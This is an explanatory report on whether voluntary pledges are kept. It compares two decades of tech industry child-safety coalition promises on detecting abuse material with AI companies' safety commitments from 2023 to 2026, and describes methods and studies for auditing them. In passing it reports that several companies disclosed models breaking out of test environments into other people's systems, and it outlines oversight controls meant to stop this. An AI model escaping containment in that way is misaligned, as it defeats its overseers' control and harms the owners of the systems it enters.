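# Are voluntary AI safety pledges kept? The record of the tech industry's child safety coalitions

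## The child safety coalitions and the AI pledges

Technology companies have made joint public promises about child sexual abuse material since 2006. AI companies, several of them the same firms, have made joint promises about the safety of their models since July 2023, most recently in September 2026. These are all voluntary pledges, meaning public promises that no law requires a company to make or keep. The record of the child safety promises includes two decades of announcements, member surveys and report counts.

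### The material, the tools and the law

Child sexual abuse material, or CSAM, means images, video or other depictions of the sexual abuse of children. American statutes and older news reports call it "child pornography". Known material is CSAM that a hotline or company has already confirmed and listed. New material is not yet on any list, either because it was made recently or because nobody has found and confirmed it.

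Companies search for known material by hash-matching, which compares a short fingerprint of a file, called a hash, with a list of hashes of known material. To detect new material, they need a classifier, a trained model that estimates whether a file or text is abusive.

Much of the material companies find is already known. Facebook studied what it had reported in October and November 2020 and found that more than 90% was identical or visually similar to something reported before. Copies of six videos made up more than half of the material. The Tech Coalition, an industry alliance, published these figures in its 2021 annual report. They call for some caution because a company that searches mainly for known files will mainly find known files, and because they predate the spread of AI image generators.

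In the United States, companies send their reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that runs a reporting channel called the CyberTipline and forwards cases to the police. The CyberTipline received 21.7 million reports in 2020, 98% of them from members of the coalition. Companies and coalitions also publish transparency reports on what they did and found. These typically give the number of accounts closed, files removed and reports sent to the authorities.

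Federal law requires companies to report the CSAM they become aware of, but not to look for it. Under section 2258A of Title 18, *Reporting requirements of providers* (2022), a provider must report "as soon as reasonably possible after obtaining actual knowledge" of the facts. Reporting is optional if abuse seems only planned or imminent. Under subsection (f), nothing in the section requires a provider to monitor its users or the content of their communications, or to "affirmatively search, screen, or scan" for evidence.

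A provider can be fined only if it "knowingly and willfully" fails to report, and there is no fine for declining to scan. For years the maximum fine was $150,000 for a first failure and $300,000 for a later one. Congress has since raised both amounts. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §2258A*, a summary of the current text, a service with at least 100 million monthly users now risks up to $850,000 for a first failure and $1 million for a later one. For smaller services, the maximums are $600,000 and $850,000.

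A service that scans nothing and learns of abuse only from user complaints can meet its federal duty with a handful of reports, while one that checks every upload must report all the abuse it finds. Most detection in the United States is therefore voluntary, and the child safety coalitions exist largely to organise and encourage it.

### The Tech Coalition from 2006 to 2026

On 27 June 2006 Microsoft (2006) announced that it had joined NCMEC, AOL, EarthLink, United Online and Yahoo in setting up a Technology Coalition inside NCMEC. The five companies gave a combined $1 million to start it. Government Technology's *Technology Coalition Established by National Center for Missing & Exploited Children* lists their four objectives: to develop technology to detect and disrupt the distribution of known images, to create a central clearinghouse for such images, to build tools for law enforcement,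 and to study the technology that offenders used. The listed objectives did not include finding uncatalogued images.

Under the working plan, NCMEC would collect known images and compute a signature for each, and every company would scan its own users' images for matches. AOL planned to start with e-mail attachments, which it was already scanning for viruses. According to CBS News' *Internet Providers To Fight Child Porn*, the companies hoped to have the database by the end of the year, but each would decide for itself how to use it.

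According to that report, senior law enforcement officials had been telling internet companies to keep customer records for longer and had suggested a law to force them. In April 2006 the Attorney General, Alberto Gonzales, gave a speech criticizing the industry for doing too little. AOL's chief counsel, John Ryan, said the coalition was partly a response to that speech. The coalition let the companies show they were willing to act, but it did nothing about customer records. The companies' promise may still have been sincere, but they made it under the threat of regulation, and the AI companies later made theirs in similar circumstances.

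The Tech Coalition relaunched itself as Project Protect on 11 June 2020, with the backing of Facebook, Google, Microsoft and 15 other companies (Jacques, 2020, *Joint initiative by technology companies to combat online child sexual exploitation*). It said that it had first consulted more than 40 experts. Its plan had five "pillars": new technology, collective action, independent research, the sharing of knowledge, and transparency and accountability. Under this plan, the members promised a research and innovation fund of several million dollars, a yearly forum with governments and civil society, an annual progress report, and a way for companies to benchmark their progress. They also promised reporting that would go "beyond reporting numbers" to explain how they found abuse and what kinds they found.

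These promises were easier to check than those of 2006. Anyone can see whether an annual report has appeared, though it is harder to establish whether its contents are "meaningful", another word from the announcement. The first report came out in 2021. By then member companies were funding the coalition, which accepted no money from government agencies or from NCMEC, the organisation that had housed it at the start.

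The coalition has grown quickly since. Ten companies joined in 2024, including Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which brought the total to 47, according to the Tech Coalition's *2024 Annual Report*. Thirteen more joined in 2025, including the chipmaker Nvidia and the image-generation company Stability AI. The Tech Coalition's *Annual transparency report 2025* lists 60 members at the end of that year, and NCMEC (2026) gave the number as more than 60 in July 2026. Besides the large platforms, the members now include game makers, payment firms and a dating-style app for teenagers. The coalition also runs Lantern, a system for companies to share signals about suspected offenders, and Pathways, which offers free tools and advice to companies that have not joined.

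The coalition's board consists of senior staff from member companies: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Roblox, Snap, TikTok, Verizon and Yubo. One of its jobs is to review the members' self-reported progress, which the coalition measures in "mileposts", each standing for one voluntary improvement.

Even simple facts in this record are worth checking. In the 2025 report, Google describes itself as a founding member of the coalition, but Microsoft's statement from the day of the founding names five companies, and Google is not one of them. Google may mean the 2020 relaunch, or it may have joined soon after the founding. The discrepancy is small, but the coalition printed Google's description without comment.

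### The AI pledges from 2023 to 2026

The first joint AI pledge came on 21 July 2023, when the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined on 12 September. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the commitments as a step to take while the administration worked on regulation. According to the law firm Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023), all fifteen companies promised to test models internally and externally before release, guard against cyberattack and insider theft, label AI-generated content, and share information about risks.

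Within days, Ee and O'Brien pointed out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the companies had promised red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm, without saying how the results would affect the decision to release it. A company could therefore release a model despite alarming test results and still keep its pledge.

The Safety by Design pledge, announced on 23 April 2024, is the one AI pledge that deals directly with CSAM. Thorn, a nonprofit that builds technology against child sexual abuse, organised it with All Tech Is Human, a group that promotes responsible technology. Thorn (2024) named nine companies that made the pledge: Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI. They agreed to make their models less capable of producing CSAM, detect AI-generated CSAM more reliably, limit the distribution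 of models used to produce it, and publish progress updates. Hugging Face, Inflection and Amazon's cloud division helped write the paper that sets out the principles, but Thorn's announcement does not list them among the companies that committed to follow it.

A month later, at an AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a policy, called a frontier safety framework, on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below the thresholds it had set.

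The newest pledge is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. The grand title is less alarming than it looks: "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, explain. Leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the two-page document, which sets out four layers of control. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes them:

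- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from breaking into other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes the problems.

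Trump called the accord "morally binding". House Speaker Mike Johnson, who announced it with him, called it a "statement of principles", according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reported that the administration announced no means of enforcement. Trump did say that he would appoint someone to oversee the agreement and a committee of about ten people to watch over it. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) added that the companies were already taking some of these measures in some form, or had promised them before. This complicates any later judgment of the accord, because a company can keep such a promise without changing anything.

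The signatories left open the possibility of legislation, writing that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in time. Trump opposes new federal rules for AI, so the pressure on the companies in 2026 differed somewhat from that in 2006. It came from public alarm after several companies disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and into other people's systems.

### Companies that have made both kinds of promise

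Many of the same companies have joined child safety coalitions and signed AI pledges. The table shows eight of them, all members of the Tech Coalition. A dash means that the company had not signed the pledge when it was announced. The 2023 column covers both rounds.

| Company | Place in the Tech Coalition | White House, 2023 | Safety by Design, April 2024 | Seoul, May 2024 | White House accord, 2026 |
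|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Board | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Board | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Board | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Member since 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Founder, board | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Amazon | Board | Yes | – | Yes | – |
| Nvidia | Member since 2025 | Yes | – | – | Yes |
| Stability AI | Member since 2025 | Yes | Yes | – | – |

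Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic appear in every column. Microsoft has made joint child safety promises for twenty years. xAI signed in Seoul and again in 2026, but was not part of the 2023 commitments or the launch of the Safety by Design pledge.

Several companies have made both kinds of pledge, but the older child safety pledges are easier to check than the newer AI pledges. CSAM is a crime with a settled definition, companies can count matches against a list, and NCMEC receives the reports and keeps its own tally. Auditors have no comparable list of misaligned models against which to check a new one. If companies have struggled to keep, or even to document, their child safety pledges, that is a reason to expect trouble with the AI pledges. If they have kept them, it would help to know which features of the pledges, the law or the surrounding pressure made the difference.

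## How to check whether a pledge has been kept

Checking a pledge takes five steps:

1. Fix the text and its date, because companies reword and withdraw pledges.
2. Split the text into single promises. For each one, note who must do what, by when, and what would show that they had done it.
3. Grade the evidence, which can be the company's word, a published document, an outside test or an answer that the law compels.
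4. Ask what the company would have done without the pledge.
5. Score each promise as kept, partly kept, broken or impossible to tell.

The White House commitments of 2023 are a good case to practise on because they are short, public and old enough to have a record. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores 16 companies on them: the original 15 and Apple, which joined in July 2024.

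### The text and the promises in it

The commitments exist in two versions. The first seven companies agreed in July to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), in which promises about particular models apply only to models "more powerful than the current industry frontier", which then meant GPT-4 and its rivals. Eight more companies agreed in September to a revised version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), which covers any model more powerful than the company's own best. A company that trails its rivals must therefore test and report on its strongest new model under the September version, but not under the July one.

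The September text also has more exceptions. In July the companies promised to test their models for a list of risks, including whether a model can copy itself. In September the promise applied only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", so the maker of an image generator could reasonably skip part of the list. Wang and colleagues quoted the July wording and scored all 16 companies against it. Only OpenAI and Anthropic, which both joined in July, received the point.

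Companies also drop promises altogether. According to *Also, Anthropic Removes a Core Safety Commitment*, in 2026 Anthropic gave up a promise never to release catastrophically harmful AI. Anyone judging what Anthropic did before that change needs a copy of the original promise.

Once the text is fixed, the next step is to split each commitment into its separate promises. One of the eight commitments concerns model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. A thief who copies them can run the model without the company's safeguards. The company promises to limit access to staff who need it, run a programme that detects insider threats, and store the weights securely. It has to do all three, starting immediately, but the text does not specify what would show that it had. Some of the commitments call for outside oversight, but Fortune (2023) noted on the day of the announcement that they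 gave no detail on who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

Some passages are too vague to take apart like this. In the commitment on societal risks, companies "commit generally to" empowering trust and safety teams, advancing safety research and privacy, and "protecting children". It is hard to name anything that "protecting children" rules out or any particular act that it requires, so it is hard to show that a company has broken the promise. A company can do one useful thing for children and several harmful ones, and still cite the useful one as evidence that it kept its word.

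The commitment on public reporting is much more precise. Companies promise to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". If a company releases a major model without a report, everyone can see that it has broken the promise. Companies have only a little room to argue about the word "significant".

Even a precisely worded pledge can be hard to check. "Limiting access to model weights to those whose job function requires it" is very precise, but only people inside the company can see whether the company does it.

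Loose wording also lets weak efforts pass. The companies promised to reward outsiders who report flaws in their AI systems (a "bug bounty"). A year later, Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses AI companies, reviewed their programmes and told Transformer that even a bounty that excludes many problems with models "arguably complies" (*AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*). Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards, from their programmes.

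### Grading the evidence

A company's own word is the weakest evidence that it has kept a pledge. In February 2024, 27 technology companies signed an accord in Munich on deceptive AI content in elections. The Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University, rated their progress a year later in *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025). It asked the companies for statements and considered only their answers and the web pages they linked to. According to a separate appendix on its method, it accepted written claims as truthful without verifying them independently. This is a fair way to find out what companies claim to have done, but a company could have earned a good rating by exaggerating.

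A pledge is easier to check when the company publishes a document, such as a safety report or a security policy. The document has a date and definite contents, so outsiders can quote it back to the company and employees can notice if it is false, although the company still decides what goes into it.

Outside tests vary in how much they can establish. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that publication alone cannot show whether AI companies are safe, because many of the details are confidential for good reasons and take an expert to interpret. They propose four "AI Assurance Levels". At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them, and their conclusions mostly cover one particular system. At the highest, auditors examine the whole organisation and can rule out serious deception by the company. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues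 rated the best existing practice at level 1 and considered levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible. Fortune (2026) described level 1 as some outside testing with limited access, similar to what the AI companies already had.

Brundage and colleagues also found that developers can strongly influence when such assessments happen, what they cover and what gets published. A statement that "independent experts tested the model" is therefore of little use until readers know what the experts could see and whether the company could withhold their findings.

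Compelled disclosure means that a regulator can legally require a company to answer questions, with penalties for refusal. Its main advantage is that the regulator picks the questions, so the company cannot leave out an awkward subject. The answers still come from the company, and a well-equipped outside auditor may learn more about technical matters. The White House commitments did not give anyone the power to demand answers.

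Even excellent evidence that a company kept its promise does not show that the promise had any effect. When the first seven companies signed, *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines* pointed out that they might already be following most of the provisions. The same doubt applies to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026. The best sign that a pledge made a difference is a costly practice that began after it and that similar companies outside the pledge did not adopt. Practices that a company would adopt anyway, to sell its product or obey the law, are very weak evidence.

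### Sixteen companies and thirty questions

Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, two to seven per commitment. A company got a point for each action that its published material showed it had taken. The researchers used only material that companies had deliberately released by 31 December 2024, not leaks, press reports or other people's analysis. They read the main documents, ran a search with a language model for each of the 480 combinations of company and question, and reviewed the pages it returned. For questions about a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship.

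Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations. They agreed on 363 (76%), and the whole team discussed the rest. The researchers call 76% substantial agreement, but two people guessing at random on a yes-or-no question would agree about half the time. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to the wording of the commitments.

Three of the indicators give an idea of how the scoring worked:

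- **Limiting access to weights.** A company had to show that it restricts access to the weights themselves. Restrictions on data or code did not count. Anthropic's published policy discusses tools for managing access but does not specifically mention restricting access to weights, so it got no point. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI did.
- **Reporting the results of adversarial testing.** Amazon reported that it had used internal and external red-teaming, but not the results, and got no point. Oddly, the researchers also gave Amazon no point for external red-teaming, on the ground that they had found no relevant evidence.
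- **Protecting children.** Meta got the point for working with Thorn and NCMEC, although, as the researchers themselves note, end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They had decided to credit any constructive step, even where a company was also doing the opposite.

The points for protecting children were easy to earn. Anthropic got one for reporting CSAM to NCMEC, which federal law already required companies to do when they found it. Stability AI got one for its partnerships with Thorn and All Tech Is Human, the two organisers of the Safety by Design pledge. Stability AI had signed that pledge in April, so it seems to have received credit for keeping an earlier promise by making another.

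The average score was 52%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Companies did worst on the security of model weights, where they averaged 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

These are the figures in the final abstract. An earlier draft gave an overall average of 53%, and the longer version of the paper still contains tables that give Palantir full marks for weight security, although its text gives Palantir zero. Changing Palantir's score from zero to full marks raises the average for weight security from 17% to 23%, so small differences between these percentages don't mean much.

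Companies scored highest, averaging 92%, on watermarking and other ways to mark AI-generated sound and images. But half the companies made no models that generate either, and mostly got the points by default. The eight that did make them still averaged 84%.

The scores also do not show that the pledge changed anything. The seven companies that joined in July 2023 averaged 69%, while the eight that joined in September averaged less than 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early companies' business practices already fitted the commitments better. Testing this would require scores from before the pledge or from companies that never made it, and the study has neither. Every company got the point for describing what its model can do, but such descriptions also serve as advertising. The researchers recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a pledge, partly so that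 the public can see what they changed because of it.

### Disclosure and conduct

The scores measure disclosure. A company that keeps its weights on isolated machines, lets only a handful of engineers near them and watches for insider threats would score zero out of three for weight security if it published nothing about these protections. Another company could score three out of three by publishing a detailed account of all three protections, even if it enforced them carelessly.

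Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies may "do satisfy their voluntary commitments" without providing any public evidence. The companies promised to publish such evidence only in the commitment on public reporting. A company may keep quiet about its security to avoid helping attackers, or may lack the authority to reveal what it has shared with a government. The researchers still think it fair to judge the companies on what they publish, because the pledge was public and the companies say they favour transparency. They add that at least one company met each of the three indicators on weights, so the others could probably disclose more without harm.

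That is a reasonable defence of the study as a test of accountability, but the 17% figure does not measure how well companies guard their weights and should not be quoted as if it did.

Using only companies' own material can also make them look better than they should. OpenAI got full marks for red-teaming its model o1. In 2024 the Washington Post had reported that OpenAI rushed its internal testing of another model, GPT-4o, through in a week, and Transformer quoted a whistleblower as saying, "We basically failed at the process." The findings concern different models, so they do not contradict each other, but the researchers' rules would have kept them from using such testimony about any model.

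A zero in the study can mean that a company broke its promise or just that it published nothing. The four verdicts distinguish between these cases, and the table applies them to five of the study's results.

| Company and promise | Points from Wang and colleagues | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adobe: reward outsiders who find flaws | 1 of 2 | Kept | It extended its existing bounty to its image model, Firefly |
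| Amazon: publish results of adversarial testing | 0 of 1 | Partly kept | It described the testing but left out the results |
| Stability AI: discuss societal risks in its model reports | 0 of 1 | Broken, unless the search missed a document | The promise was to publish, and the researchers found nothing |
| Anthropic: limit access to weights | 0 of 1 | Impossible to tell | It had not promised to publish its access rules |
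| Meta: protect children | 1 of 1 | Impossible to tell | The promise sets no standard |

Adobe's case shows why the exact wording matters. The companies promised to set up bounties, contests or prizes, "or to include AI systems in their existing bug bounty programs". Wang and colleagues scored these options as two indicators, so a company that did only one, as the pledge allowed, got half marks. Adobe, Amazon, Google, Inflection and Meta all got half marks this way. Under this scoring, the average for the commitment is 34%. If either option is enough, eight of the 16 companies kept the promise in full, and the average is 50%.

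## Did coalition members adopt the protections they promised?

In 2006, the founders set a deadline for only one of their plans, the shared database of known images, which was due by the end of that year. Government Technology reported that the companies planned to meet in July to draft a charter and consider a timeline for their other technology.

Google joined within months. In Senate testimony, the head of NCMEC counted Google among six companies that had started the coalition in June, which is probably why the company now calls itself a founding member.

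### The first thirteen years

NCMEC did build a database, though it is unclear whether it met the deadline. By 2019 the database held 1.6 million fingerprints. Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid created PhotoDNA in 2009, a tool that uses such fingerprints to match images. It strips the colour from an image, divides it into a grid and gives each square a value. Two images match if their values are close enough, so the tool can recognise a picture even after someone has resized or compressed it. Keller and Dance (2019), in *Child Abusers Run Rampant as Tech Companies Look the Other Way*, a New York Times investigation, reported that companies would have caught almost none of the files they flagged in 2018 without systems of this kind.

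The coalition was small for a body whose stated vision was "to eradicate online child sexual exploitation", as quoted in The Reward Foundation's commentary on the industry's failures. ProPublica's *Technology Coalition Inc*, a collection of the coalition's tax filings, shows that it took in $487 and spent $35,768 in 2015, the first year covered. In 2019 it took in $257,436 and spent $173,082, almost half of it on its one paid officer. Over those five years it spent about $720,000, less than the $1 million that its founders had put up in 2006.

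The filings leave out members' spending on their own scanning and the time of staff they lent to the coalition, so the coalition's small budget does not prove that the companies did little. But an organisation this small could hardly have built much technology or checked on its members.

Technology companies reported 45 million photos and videos in 2018, up from fewer than a million just over a decade earlier, according to The New York Times' *The Internet Is Overrun With Images of Child Sexual Abuse*. This growth is weak evidence that the pledge worked, because Facebook, which was not a founder, accounted for more than 90% of the imagery. Farid told the newspaper that companies had long been "scared to turn the lights on" because of what they would find.

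Keller and Dance also tested search engines. They wrote a program that entered more than three dozen search terms related to child abuse, blocked the resulting images from loading, and sent their web addresses to Microsoft's PhotoDNA service. Microsoft's own search engine, Bing, repeatedly returned images that PhotoDNA recognised as known abuse material, as did Yahoo and DuckDuckGo, which used Bing's results. The program found 75 such images across the three before the reporters stopped it. Microsoft said it had found and fixed some flaws, but later runs found more images. The program found none on Google's search engine, although the Canadian Center for Child Protection had records of abuse images there that Google had at first declined to remove.

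Coalition members' record on video was worse. Companies reported fewer than 50,000 videos in 2013 and more than 22 million in 2018. Yet Keller and Dance found that AOL and Yahoo, both founders of the coalition, did not scan for video at all. Google and Facebook each had a system for detecting videos, but the two systems produced incompatible fingerprints. A coalition project approved a process for sharing video fingerprints in 2017, but two years later the plan had "gone nowhere", and less than 3% of NCMEC's fingerprints were of videos.

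None of this strictly breaks the 2006 plan. The founders had promised to scan their users' images, which does not quite cover search results or videos. The 2017 video plan appeared only in confidential documents, so it was not a public pledge. But the founders did much less well against their stated objective of detecting and disrupting the distribution of known images. Although Microsoft had the list and had invented the tool, a newspaper's script could still find known images through Microsoft's search engine. It seems fairest to say that the founders partly kept their pledge, because they delivered the shared list but used it unevenly.

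### Project Protect's promises

Facebook (2020) described Project Protect, the June 2020 relaunch, as "a renewed commitment and investment" by the coalition. The coalition's income rose to $4.8 million in 2020 and $6.2 million in 2021, according to the filings on ProPublica. Within a year of the relaunch, it had put $1 million into a research fund and committed $1.25 million to developing technology with Thorn, which fulfilled its promise of a multimillion-dollar fund. By the end of 2025, the research fund had invested more than $2.75 million in 16 projects.

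The coalition's income fell to $2.3 million in 2023 and recovered to $4.3 million in 2024. In both years it spent more than it took in, and its net assets shrank from $8.3 million to $5.3 million while its membership grew from 31 to 47.

The Tech Coalition has kept its promise of an annual progress report, publishing one for every year from 2021 to 2025. It also promised members a way to benchmark themselves, and its *2022 Annual Report* describes "sector roadmaps" that set out the steps for companies of a given type. The coalition says it released these roadmaps, but they were for members, so outsiders cannot check how demanding they are.

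The Tech Coalition broke its promise to hold a forum every year. It held what it called its "First Annual" forum, with governments and civil society, in June 2021. A working group followed up on that event in 2022, but the next forum was in June 2023, by which time the coalition was calling it "biennial". Missing a conference does children little harm, and the coalition held other meetings in between.

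The coalition eventually dealt with the video problem it had failed to solve in 2017. In 2022 Google, Meta and NCMEC began a project to fingerprint known abuse videos again in both companies' formats, starting with more than 220,000 videos. In the first six months both companies found abuse material on their platforms that they had previously missed. By the end of 2025 the project had processed more than 784,000 videos, according to the Tech Coalition. In 2019 NCMEC's entire list had contained fewer than 48,000 video fingerprints. The working project started five years after the first plan was approved, and during those years companies that did scan video were searching with only part of the available list.

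### What the hashing surveys count

Project Protect did not set a target for how many members should use hash-matching. The evidence on adoption comes mainly from members' own answers to the coalition's surveys. The coalition publishes totals without naming the companies behind each answer, so outsiders cannot check individual replies.

In the 2021 survey, every member said it was using or installing hash-matching for images. PhotoDNA was the most popular tool, used by 75%. For video, 54% used hash-matching. The Tech Coalition did not say how many companies answered, but its percentages are all consistent with a total of 24, which would mean that 18 used PhotoDNA and 13 used video hashing.

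In 2025, 37 of the 57 members that responded used PhotoDNA. The number of users had roughly doubled since 2021, but their share had fallen from 75% to 65%. The share could have fallen without any company giving up the tool, because the coalition had admitted dozens of members in the meantime. These included Nvidia and the payment company Block, which have less use for an image scanner than a social network does. Members also used other tools, including Thorn's hashing product (21 members) and systems of their own (17).

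The claim that every member was at least installing image hashing also stopped being true as the coalition grew. Tech Coalition's *An Update on Voluntary Detection of CSAM* reports that 89% of members used image hashing in 2023, which means four of the 37 did not. As a coalition grows, the number of members that don't scan can rise along with the number that do.

The video figures show the same problem more clearly. The table combines the coalition's published numbers with the counts that they imply.

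| Survey year | Companies | Using video hashing | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Probably 24 | 13 | 54% |
| 2023 | 37 | 21 or 22 | 57% or 59% |
| 2024 | 45 | 23 | 51% |
| 2025 | 57 | At most 44 | At most 77% |

The two figures for 2023 come from different publications by the coalition. Tech Coalition's *Annual Report 2024* correctly presented the change from 21 users to 23 as an increase, but users fell as a share of the membership.

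The coalition reported that the number of members without video hashing fell from 17 to 13 in 2025. Because more companies answered the survey, their share of respondents fell more sharply, from 38% to 23%. But it is impossible to tell from these totals how many of the 17 adopted video hashing. Only one may have done so, if the three members that did not answer the 2025 survey were all among the 17 and every newly surveyed company already used video hashing. Or all 17 could have adopted it, while 13 newly surveyed companies had not. The coalition could resolve this by publishing results for the same group of companies each year.

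Some members outside the 13 may not be users either. In 2024, 23 of the 45 members were users and 17 had nothing, which left five in neither group. Some members may also have been in neither group in 2025, so 77% is an upper limit on the share of users that year.

A fair measure would also leave out companies with nothing to scan. In 2022, only 21 of the 31 members hosted or shared videos. A survey from February and March 2021 shows how much this matters. The coalition ran it with the WeProtect Global Alliance, an international body that works against online child abuse. It covered 32 companies, including some from outside the coalition, and let them skip a question or mark it as not relevant. WeProtect's *Global Threat Assessment* reports that 76% used video hashing, while the coalition published a figure of 54% for its own members that year. Anyone quoting either figure needs to say which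 companies it covers.

The surveys' most serious weakness is that they count companies, not the services or files those companies scan. In 2019 Microsoft could truthfully have said that it used PhotoDNA, but its business cloud, Azure, did not scan for abuse material, and its consumer storage service, OneDrive, scanned files only when somebody shared them. Some offenders got round such checks by sharing the login to an account instead of the files in it. Encryption creates another gap, because a company cannot run ordinary hash-matching on messages it cannot read. Nine members offered end-to-end encrypted messaging in 2022. The surveys are decent evidence that more companies have the tools, but they provide very little evidence about how much known material still gets through.

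### A European pledge that outsiders tested

Unlike the coalition's pledges, the European Union's Safer Social Networking Principles were tested by outsiders. In February 2009, companies including Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Yahoo agreed to seven principles for protecting minors on social networks, covering matters such as privacy settings, tools for reporting abuse and the handling of those reports. The principles concerned children's safety in general rather than CSAM detection, but they were also voluntary, and several of the companies belonged to the Technology Coalition.

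Each company wrote a declaration of how it was meeting the principles. The European Commission then paid researchers to check these declarations. Elisabeth Staksrud and Bojana Lobe published the first assessment, *Evaluation of the Implementation of the Safer Social Networking Principles for the EU*, in 2010. They compared each declaration with the principles. Testers in several countries, some posing as children, then opened accounts on the services to see whether the protections existed and worked.

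Most services offered a way to report abuse, as they had declared, but only about a third replied when testers used it to ask for help. A survey asking companies whether they had a reporting tool would have shown high compliance and missed the lack of replies. About 40% of the services made the profiles of users under 18 visible only to friends by default.

Verónica Donoso led a second round in 2011. Of the 14 services in its first batch, only Bebo and MySpace made minors' profiles visible only to approved contacts by default. The principles offered this setting as an example of what a company might do, so the other 12 had not necessarily broken their pledge by leaving it out.

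The assessments also have limits, because a tester sees only what a user sees and cannot tell how a company ranks reports or what it passes to the police. Still, at modest cost, the assessments revealed facts that were not in any declaration.

Nothing comparable seems to have followed the Voluntary Principles to Counter Online Child Sexual Exploitation and Abuse, which the governments of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States published in March 2020. The eleven principles cover known and new abuse material, grooming and livestreamed abuse. Facebook, Google, Microsoft, Roblox, Snap and Twitter helped shape them and supported them at the launch. But under the principles, companies "seek to" do each thing, which a company can claim after almost any effort, and there are no deadlines. It is not known how far those companies, or any others, changed their practices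 as a result.

### Did membership make the difference?

Even if every survey answer were accurate, the coalition might deserve little credit for its members' protections. Companies that already take child safety seriously are more likely to apply and to be admitted. Because of this effect, which statisticians call selection, members could look better than other companies even if membership did nothing.

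The admission rules seem to have had an effect on Wizz, a social app for teenagers and young adults. According to the Tech Coalition, Wizz improved its detection tools, set up reporting to NCMEC and updated its safety standards, with the coalition's help, in order to qualify for membership in 2025. A newcomer like this can raise the adoption figures on the day it joins. Other companies may have had the same protections for years before they applied, and the totals do not distinguish them from companies that added protections in order to join.

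Selection can also work in the opposite direction, because the companies with the worst problems may have the most to gain from the better reputation that membership brings. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found something like this in the American chemical industry in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). After a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal killed thousands of people in 1984, the industry's trade association created Responsible Care, a programme whose members promised to improve their record on health, safety and the environment. In its early years the programme had no outside certification, and the association did not expel companies for falling short.

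King and Lenox used a measure that did not depend on the programme, because American law requires industrial plants above a certain size to report their releases of toxic chemicals whether or not their owners are members. They weighted these releases by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with those expected for its size and type. They followed members and non-members from 1987 to 1996. The companies that joined tended to be dirtier than their peers to begin with, and after the programme started they improved more slowly than non-members.

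Members could truthfully say their emissions were falling, because the whole industry was getting cleaner. The comparison with non-members undermined the programme's claim to have caused the decline. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions. Their study cannot prove that sanctions would have made the programme effective, because no company in the programme faced them.

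*Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), a later study by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, used data up to 2001 and a method meant to correct for selection. It estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted air emissions by about 16% relative to similar plants outside the programme. However, a companion study by the same researchers found that membership made industrial accidents much less likely. One possible explanation is that an explosion seriously harms a company whatever it has promised, while steady emissions are easier to ignore. The programme seems to have achieved one of its aims and failed at another, so a single verdict on the pledge would have been wrong.

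This study would be hard to repeat for the Tech Coalition. Chemical plants inside and outside Responsible Care reported the same thing under the same law. But technology companies are not required to look for abuse, so a rise in their reports can reflect more abuse, more users or better detection, as NCMEC has cautioned. Almost all CyberTipline reports also come from coalition members, so there are hardly any other companies to compare them with. The coalition now helps non-members too, and in 2025, 41 companies in its programme for them obtained licences for PhotoDNA. If those companies improve as fast as members do, the coalition may be the reason.

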